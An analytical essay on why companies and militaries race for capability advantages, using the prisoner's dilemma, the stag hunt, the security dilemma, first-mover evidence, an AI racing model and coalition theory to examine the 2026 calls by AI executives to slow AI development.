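# Whether Companies and Militaries Can Be Persuaded to Forgo a Capability Advantage

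## Why competitors keep going when all would gain by stopping

Companies and armed forces sometimes decline to build or use something that would put them ahead of a rival. More often they go ahead, and many do so while saying that everyone would be safer if all of them stopped. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who run competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies, all endorsed slower AI development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Any of them could have slowed down alone that day. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) made the same point about the leading AI start-ups and listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, profit, and opposition from President Trump. The companies' proposals depended on rivals joining in. This condition may be an excuse, or it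 may be a sensible response to a competitor's position. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two accounts of that position, and they call for different remedies.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or use a capability that one could have. A country with no engineers able to build a weapon shows no restraint by lacking it. A competitor can decline to research a capability, research it but not build it, build it but not deploy it, or deploy it but never use it. A competitor that stops at a late stage can reverse its decision quickly. A state with a weapon in storage, for example, can do so within days.

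Restraint also differs in how far it depends on others. Unilateral restraint means holding back whatever rivals do. A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if named others do the same. In collective restraint, a group holds back under a common rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps that roughly follow this order. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's) whatever its rivals did. Frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models of their time) in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian states. In September, Anthropic therefore took on only the inspection alone, since the limits on speed required agreement with other companies. In November, in *We Must Pace the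 Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported further voluntary steps but also called for legislation that would bind everyone.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation to the result they get. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, contains one about autonomous weapons. If two states both accept a strict limit that each can check, they keep rough military parity and run less risk of accidental escalation. If only the rival accepts the limit, a state gains a decisive edge in the air, which is its best outcome. If it alone accepts the limit, the rival's swarms outmatch its aircraft, which is its worst. If neither accepts, both pay for a dangerous arms race. Scoring the outcomes from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst gives this table, with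 A's score first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If competitor B holds back, competitor A scores 3 by holding back and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A scores 1 by holding back and 2 by going ahead. Going ahead earns A one more point whatever B does, so A does not have to guess B's choice. B reasons the same way, so both go ahead and score 2 each, when they would have scored 3 each if both had held back.

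Promising each other to hold back does not change the payoffs. A still gains a point by breaking its promise, either to exploit B if it believes B's promise or to protect itself if it doesn't. Friendly statements also carry little information. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article in political science, advised a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by exploiting the other side and stress what it would gain by working together, but a state that planned to cheat would say the same things.

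A penalty helps because it changes the scores. Suppose an outside authority fines a side 1.5 points for going ahead while the other holds back. Going ahead alone now brings 2.5 points, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so a side that expects the other to comply has no reason to cheat.

Repetition can also encourage restraint. If the two competitors meet repeatedly, and each will permanently abandon restraint once the other cheats, then cheating scores 4 once and 2 in every later round, while holding back scores a steady 3. Restraint then scores at least as well overall as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Repetition helps less in a race that a single breach might settle. Jervis suggested breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not.

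### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate, but only if it expects the other to do so. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post until they trap the stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others go hungry. Jervis applied the same ranking to arms. Each state most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while others are not, then an arms race, and finally being disarmed while others are armed.

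| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes ahead** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that two of each player's scores have swapped, so joint restraint now brings 4 and going ahead alone brings 3. A now does best by doing whatever B does. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria (outcomes in which neither side gains by changing course alone), joint restraint and both going ahead, and both players prefer joint restraint. A will hold back without the threat of a fine if it has good reason to believe that B will too.

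How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on the scores. Let *p* be the probability that B holds back, and treat the scores as amounts. Holding back then brings A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and going ahead brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A does better by holding back when *p* is above one half. If joint restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, A would need only 12.5 percent confidence. If it stayed at 4 but being left behind were worth −10 instead of 1, A would need more than 92 percent. This arithmetic underlies Jervis's view that fear of being exploited drives such races more than anything else.

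Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, can provide assurance. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, distinguish it from a commitment device, which changes the payoffs. Verification leaves the payoffs alone and lets each side see that the other is still complying. They argue that it need not be perfect, because the required confidence is always below certainty and falls as joint restraint becomes more valuable relative to a race. That holds if the other payoffs stay the same. A player who also fears being left behind will want much better verification, as in the 92 percent case.

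Competitors who all prefer the same outcome may still fail to reach it. Jervis notes that a hunter may doubt the others because one of them might misunderstand the situation, chase a passing rabbit on impulse, or distrust a third hunter. Voicing these doubts makes cooperation less likely, because it gives the others a reason to leave first.

### Which table applies

The two games differ in whether a competitor would go ahead if it knew for certain that its rival was holding back. That depends on how much it values being ahead and how much it fears a danger that both would face.

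*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which two safe players earn 1 each per round and two unsafe players earn 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earns 2.4 against 0.6. Within a single round there is no dilemma, because both players prefer that both be unsafe, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. But unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster over the race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each in total, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. These totals are equal at a risk of about 13 percent. Above that level both players would gain if both were safe, but being unsafe still earns a player more in each round, whatever the other does.

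So a company that sees little danger may be in neither of the two games. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described his vision of AI's future as more optimistic than those of the executives who wanted the slowdown. Proof that rivals would comply won't persuade a player who prefers to race. One such player is also enough to make a stag hunter race, because its best reply to a rival who goes ahead is to go ahead too.

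Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, an AI system vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt, or what they call a trust dilemma. They start from a premise held by those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes. A system able to overwhelm a great power could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever commanded it would escape the checks of their own political system. A state that accepts the premise should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

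The argument is good if a government believes all of this. A government that believes in the military advantage but also trusts its engineers, air defences and constitution would still see going ahead alone as its best outcome, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma. Even a frightened government may race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It builds anyway because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. By the same reasoning, an inspection regime that brought the 20 percent below 10 would reverse the decision.

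The size of the sacrifice also matters. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But in the September essay that ABC News quoted, he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" development "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". The same person can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over a halt and something closer to a stag hunt over a modest limit, because a modest limit leaves less to gain by cheating and less to lose if others cheat.

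People have long disagreed about the cell of the table that shows how bad it is to be cheated. When the United States debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters held, in a line Jervis quotes, that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

Greater fear of catastrophe does not always make restraint more likely. If both sides going ahead would be worse for each than being left behind, the competition becomes a game of Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not stop, so that the other will. In that situation, warnings of catastrophe can give an advantage to the side that looks more reckless.

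### The security dilemma

A side that goes ahead often thinks it is only protecting itself, though both tables treat going ahead as a choice to compete. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem political scientists have called the security dilemma since the 1950s. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open. Jervis points out that such a navy would inevitably threaten any country whose trade or coast it could attack, whatever the British intended.

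The trap is harder to escape when leaders do not see it. A government that knows its own aims are peaceful may take a rival's alarm as proof of the rival's bad intent. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The second is whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When offence has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because states wrongly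 believed that offence had the advantage, when trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defender. Nuclear missiles on submarines are close to the opposite case. One side's missile submarines are poor weapons against the other's, so each side can add to its fleet without forcing the other to respond, and a state can show good faith by not building anti-submarine forces that would threaten its rival's fleet.

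A rival that sees a new general-purpose AI model probably cannot tell what its owner intends to use it for. Katzke and Futerman judge AI's military and civilian applications nearly indistinguishable, and Amodei expects the same systems that carry the risks to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. If superintelligence might also undo nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival would see even a protective project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman think a dedicated superintelligence project would be easier to tell apart from ordinary AI work, partly because it would need huge data centres, and they base their hopes for an agreement on this difference.

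Companies face a milder version of the problem. Anthropic wants to lead so that it can pull competitors towards safer practice, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader's call for restraint can also look like a competitive move. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that a refusal would expose "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in one's own favour.

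Suspicion is sometimes correct. Jervis observes that British leaders in the 1930s, wary of provoking an insecure Germany, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### Who decides

The discussion so far has treated A and B as single players, but every company and state contains many decision-makers. In a company, the executives choose what to build and when to release it, but the board can replace them. Shareholders elect the board, and if one person holds most of the votes, as Zuckerberg long has at Meta, that person can overrule nearly everyone. Investors without that power can still supply or withhold the money for the next round of computing.

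People with a stake in an AI company value the outcomes of racing and slowing down differently. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace, and Karpf pointed to the company's talk of a $30 trillion market. Investors who buy shares because of that figure have a direct interest in speed. Altman put off OpenAI's share offering beyond 2026, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, also backed the call for a slower pace, but his endorsement does not commit Alphabet's board.

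A state's political leaders share the decision with the armed services and the firms that supply them. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival has to consider what the next government will want. He expects cooperation to be especially hard where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake. Pressing needs at home make cooperation easier by making an arms race more expensive. Officers within a service can also disagree about a rival's motives. He cites a survey from the 1970s in which 36 percent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive.

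Persuading a company or an army therefore means changing what particular people expect or stand to lose, and doing so for enough of them to carry the decision. A chief executive who already sees the situation as a stag hunt needs evidence about what rivals will do, and more warnings will add little. An investor who would profit from going ahead alone needs to face a penalty, or a rule that removes the profit. A general may need to see all the possible outcomes. In 1903, for example, a British army memorandum compared the possible results of building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It covered Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured the railway. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis.

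## What a competitor loses by waiting

A competitor that holds back while a rival goes ahead loses whatever the rival gains by being first. Economists call that gain a first-mover advantage if later entrants cannot easily take it away. Some pioneers have kept a market for decades, while others went bankrupt and their successors learned from them what to build. How much a competitor loses by waiting therefore depends on how long the rival's lead lasts and what the rival can do with it.

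### Being first in business

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the standard account in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A pioneer may gain a technological lead through patents or because its costs fall with experience. It may buy up scarce inputs, such as mineral deposits or good shop sites, before anyone else knows what they are worth. It may also benefit from switching costs, since customers who have trained their staff on one product will not change to another unless the improvement justifies retraining them.

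Followers have advantages too. They can copy, wait to see what customers want, and enter with newer technology while the pioneer is still paying for its old factories. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues found in 1981 that imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as inventing it, and that rivals copied about 60 percent of patented innovations within four years.

Early surveys found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis showed in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) that much of this figure came from the way the surveys were done. The surveys covered only surviving firms and let successful firms describe themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used reports written at the time to trace 50 product categories. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10 percent. The firms that led these markets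 during their early growth entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

Head starts have also become shorter. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort (2001) studied 46 products introduced over a century and measured how long the first seller of each had the market to itself. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. A chief executive who believes a few months' delay would lose a market permanently is therefore predicting something unusual.

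An AI company that waits could find itself short of advanced chips, which are scarce and mostly bought up by the leading companies. But copying is fast. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, in January 2025. DeepSeek reportedly trained it for under $6 million. Within days or weeks, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to their customers.

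### Two military leads

Armed forces have more reason than companies to fear coming second, because a lost war may be fatal, which is rarely true of a lost market. In December 1906, Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other battleship afloat. It carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. Most of those earlier ships belonged to Britain or its friends, so the Royal Navy had devalued its own fleet. Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that the new ship had made the fleet obsolete at the height of its strength. The ship's defenders replied that the United States and Japan were already planning similar vessels, so Britain could only choose whether to be first.

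Germany's first equivalent, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's *Dreadnought*. Britain did gain from the delay, because Germany laid down no battleships for almost two years while it redesigned its own. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for the bigger ships, which took until 1914. But it now had to match a handful of new ships instead of dozens of old ones. By 1909 German building had so alarmed the British public that the government ordered eight more dreadnoughts in a single year. Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914, but only because it had kept outspending Germany.

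The American nuclear monopoly was a far larger advantage, and it lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. It did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that June. Historians still dispute whether it deterred an attack on Western Europe. The United States had few bombs for most of the period. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen put the stockpile at 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The Baruch Plan, an American offer to place atomic energy under international control, was never adopted.

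American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a Central Intelligence Agency memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had sped up the Soviet program, and its first weapon closely copied an American design. Anyone who claims that a lead in a new technology will be decisive has to explain how its holder would use it before the rival caught up. In the 1940s the only sure way to do that was a preventive war, which Washington was unwilling to start.

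### Trading safety for speed

Fear of coming second can also make a competitor work less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which teams gain speed by skimping on precautions.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capabilities are spread widely, so differences in capability usually decide the race and a team gains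 little by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The team therefore gains *εse*/*µ*.
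- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team therefore loses *ε*/*n*.

If the gain is larger, every team cuts its safety further, and if the loss is larger, every team restores some. They settle where *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ* / (*n* × *e*),

or total safety if that figure comes to more than 1.

| Capability spread | Enmity | Safety with two teams | Safety with five teams |
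|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the top row, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five, and every team is worse off than if all had kept to total safety. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a one-in-five chance of working. If winning with a working AI is worth 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 under total safety. Halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the capability spread, and it is easier to do because rivals can merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

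The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, a spread of 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability. It rises to one in three when each team knows only its own, because a team that finds itself weak takes risks to compensate, and to five in twelve when both capabilities are public.

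Suppose capabilities are public and the leader's exceeds the runner-up's by *Δ*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety to *s* − *Δ*, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can maintain a safety level of at most its lead divided by the enmity without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader with a rival close behind therefore has almost no room for caution. The ordering has exceptions, since public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and spread are both low. Total ignorance is never less safe than either.

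AI companies publish test scores with each new system, so they are close to the public case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where competitors know each other's capabilities. Inspection need not be dangerous, because the harmful knowledge in their model is about capability, and an evaluator who reports only on a company's precautions reveals little about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

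Other assumptions matter more. In the model, safety only slows a team down, but a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that a team may need some safety for its system to work in the real world. That would keep teams from dropping all precautions, at least those against faults that customers notice. The winner in the model also takes the whole prize, though the business record and the nuclear monopoly give little reason to expect that. Nobody has measured enmity or capability spread for real companies. The formula is good evidence about which changes make a race safer, but the 50 and 80 percent figures are not forecasts.

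### The lead as a budget for delay

In September 2026 Amodei made an argument much like the formula for the public case. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent and, if the risks did not materialize, dominate democracies militarily. The leader can therefore use its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present position, to work on safety. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct".

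Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The hardware gap is much wider. An analysis reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* put the computing capacity of Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic thought the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The first of these estimates is inferred from chips and the second is a hope, so seven months is the safer figure for how much lead the United States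 has to lose. However, that figure predates the much faster progress that Amodei says began in the summer of 2026. If he is right, a month's lead now represents a larger difference in capability than it did when Epoch measured it.

A modest slowdown gives up little each month, as Amodei says, but the losses add up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and the follower moves at the leader's old pace. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in seven months. If the leader slows to 80 percent of its old pace, the follower catches up in 35 months, during which the leader makes 28 months' worth of progress. Either way, the leader has delayed itself by seven months when the lead runs out. Amodei wanted "even an extra year or two" for research on making AI systems behave as intended, which is more than a seven-month lead allows.

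If the leader's 20 percent cut in speed also slows the follower by 10 percent, the lead lasts 70 months and allows 14 months of delay, twice as much as before. The follower may well slow down, because Chinese companies partly learn from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason to start with domestic limits, because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to learn from. The essay *America First* adds that a follower dependent on the leader's models might be unable to take the lead if the leader slowed, but finds little evidence for such dependence.

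Dodge and Hochberg argue instead that China gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up, because it is behind in models and hardware. They expect Beijing to sign any agreement and then cheat. Yet they also think DeepSeek almost certainly trained on Western models' output. The more China relies on that output, the less an American slowdown would help it.

David Sacks, the former Trump official who dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, thought they could give up their lead without anyone's help. He told them that, because they were the frontier, they could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing between themselves not to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to the waiver of competition law and the government approval process they wanted in exchange. He thought product liability and market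 pressure already disciplined them.

Sacks has a point, since nothing stopped either company from slowing down that week. But the seven-month lead belongs to American companies as a group. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is far shorter, and in the model a leader's safety depends on its gap to the runner-up. A company that slowed down alone would use up its own lead long before the country's. The two companies can use the seven months only if they slow down together.

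Amodei wanted to protect the American lead by denying China advanced chips, and his essay drew criticism in China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the essay proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony". The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the gap. A larger lead gives the United States more time only if China does not act first. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics on the risk that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

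According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argued in November that America's advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. On 6 December he wrote that the United States should not pause unless China did too. He called the odds of China joining "very low" and added, "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

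### Whether the race is worth winning

Like the British railway memorandum of 1903, the Armstrong model leaves out the outcome in which nobody builds anything. One team always wins, and the teams can only choose how careful to be. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, disputed that picture in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argued that the winner of an arms race at least ends up armed, whereas the winner of a race to superhuman AI may end up dead along with everyone else. If that is likely enough, racing is against a player's own interest, and no player would be tempted to break an agreement to hold back. She was also struck that people who thought they might build a machine able to remake the world dismissed coordinating with one another as delusional.

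Her later article in *Time*, *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), compared the developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by walking carefully, but one person reasons that somebody else may sprint, and that he would sprint more safely than they would.

Amodei's reply, in effect, is that some developers can race more safely than others. In his November essay he argued that the risk of disaster depends on how the builder trains, tests and safeguards the system, and he rejected the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. This is a good reason to care who builds AI but a weaker reason to hurry, since a careful builder who joins a race also makes the others go faster. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of pulling rivals towards superintelligence while also pulling them towards its own safety standards, which he considers woefully inadequate.

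Suppose that a rival working alone and unhurried has a 60 percent chance of building AI safely, and that a race would lower this to 40 percent for whoever wins. Under the model's payoffs, a competitor that stands aside can expect 0.6(1 − *e*), while one that races with an even chance of winning can expect 0.4(1 − *e*/2). These are equal when *e* is one half, so a competitor that values a rival's success at more than half of its own should stand aside purely out of self-interest. If it values that success at less than half, it should race, even though racing raises the risk of disaster from 40 to 60 percent.

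AI Impacts asked on its blog what exactly prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say AI could be a huge danger to humanity, from agreeing to pause. One possible answer is that a person can sincerely fear the technology and still race if he sufficiently dislikes whoever would probably win instead. He would prefer that everyone paused, but that depends on people who fear the technology less.

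Other critics think that leading in AI brings less advantage than competitors imagine. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that putting AI to use at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. Bauschard makes a related point about drones, which need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as software. The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so each further advance earns less while the cost of computing keeps growing. On this view, every company would gain from a joint slowdown. A smaller advantage also leaves each company with less to lose by holding back, but one that slowed down alone would still lose its position.

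Some of the people who describe the prize as enormous stand to gain from saying so. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a long campaign by technology executives. China may be as dangerous as they believe, but a government that accepts their account will put a higher value on *e*, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes every team in the race less careful, including the American ones.

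## How large a coalition must be and what keeps members in it

Two rivals that want to hold back only have to convince each other. With ten, each has to guess how many others will join and whether the group would continue without it.

In 1969, after a blow from a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, another professional hockey player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), uses the remark to introduce a version of the prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player can hold back or go ahead, and is better off going ahead whatever the others do. But every player is also better off when more of the others hold back.

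Schelling looked for the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together even if everybody else goes ahead. He called its size *k*. Free riders, who benefit from others' restraint without holding back themselves, do better than the members, but the members still do better than they would if nobody held back.

How *k*, the smallest coalition whose members gain by cooperating, changes with the number of players depends on the problem. If whalers want a lighthouse, they can come out ahead once enough of them share the cost, however many others use the light for free. If they agree to limit their catch to save the whales, their success depends on how many others keep hunting without limit. When too many do, the whalers who hold back gain nothing, however large their group. A shared fund for safety research resembles the lighthouse, while a ban on a weapon that would let any one holdout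 win a war resembles the whaling agreement.

In some situations, such as the stag hunt, holding back becomes the better choice once enough others do it. Everyone else will then join without being forced. Schelling noticed that a group can be large enough to benefit its own members but still too small to make everyone else want to join.

A rule can also change what people infer from a choice. Bobby Hull, who played hockey for Chicago, said players went without helmets out of vanity. Schelling pointed out that nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. An officer who proposes giving up a weapon may likewise look weak if his service would be the only one to do so.

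### An agreement that enforces itself

A league can order its players to wear helmets, but no authority can give orders to sovereign states. An agreement between them therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how much such agreements can achieve.

Suppose that each of ten competitors can hold back at a cost of 10 to itself, and that its restraint is worth 4 to every competitor, itself included. A competitor that holds back alone pays 10, gets 4 and loses 6. The more of them hold back, the better everyone does:

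| Number holding back | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 90 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 120 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 | 270 |
| 10 | 30 | – | 300 |

Schelling's *k*, the smallest number of members who gain by holding back together, is three here, because two would lose. Suppose the members decide as a group and hold back only while they jointly gain from it. If one of three leaves, the other two stop holding back and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so nobody leaves. An outsider gets 12 and would get only 6 as the fourth member, so nobody joins either. A group of four is unstable because any member can leave and get 12 instead of 6 while the other three keep holding back.

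The agreement therefore stops at three members. They get 2 each and the seven outsiders get 12 each, whereas each would have got 30 if all ten had held back. The payoffs don't determine which three will join, and every competitor would prefer to stay outside.

With a hundred competitors and the same costs and benefits, the stable group still has three members, but it achieves 3 percent of what full cooperation would bring, down from 30 percent. Both of Barrett's models led to the general conclusion that self-enforcing agreements do little when many countries share a resource.

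A bigger benefit from restraint makes the agreement smaller. If each competitor's restraint were worth 6 to every competitor instead of 4, two members would be enough for both to gain from holding back, and the agreement would stop at two. If it were worth only 1.1, members would gain only if all ten joined, so all ten would stay in, for a gain of 1 each. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often harder to achieve when there is more to gain from it.

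The limit of three follows from these particular figures, though in a common family of climate models at most three countries take part, for different reasons (Harstad 2024, *On International Cooperation*). Real treaties often have far more members, so either they require little of their members or something outside these simple models keeps members in.

### Penalties on outsiders

Once at least three others are holding back, a competitor that joins them loses 10 and gains 4 from its own restraint, for a net loss of 6. A penalty of 6 for staying out would leave it indifferent. Any larger penalty would make joining the better choice, so all ten competitors would join.

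Members usually have to impose the penalty themselves, so its size depends on how many there are. Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 1. With five members, an outsider gets 15 by staying out and 14 by joining. With seven, it gets 21 by staying out and 22 by joining. A group that starts with three members is still stuck at three, but a group that somehow reaches seven will grow to ten. The problem the treaty addresses is a prisoner's dilemma, but the decision to join has become a coordination game, in which each party wants to join only if enough others do. Barrett thinks this combination has confused people.

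A minimum participation clause removes the risk of joining too early, because the agreement binds nobody until a set number have signed. If the minimum is eight, signing has no effect unless at least eight competitors sign. The eighth to sign raises its own payoff from 0 to 22. The ninth gets 26 instead of the 24 it would get by staying out, and the tenth gets 30 instead of 27. No competitor can lose by signing, whatever it expects the others to do.

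States that hope to free-ride may still accept such a clause. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) lets the countries in its model choose the minimum number of members themselves. They still choose a clause that constrains them, and it holds a partial group together.

A clause requiring all ten competitors to sign before the agreement takes effect could in theory secure full participation without any penalty, because any competitor that refused would lose 30. But if one refuses anyway, the other nine can abandon the agreement and get nothing, or drop the clause, go ahead without the holdout and get 26 each. A competitor that expects them to go ahead will refuse and get 36. The required number of signatures must therefore be one below which members really would abandon the agreement, unless a penalty makes holding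 out unattractive.

### When a threat to punish is not credible

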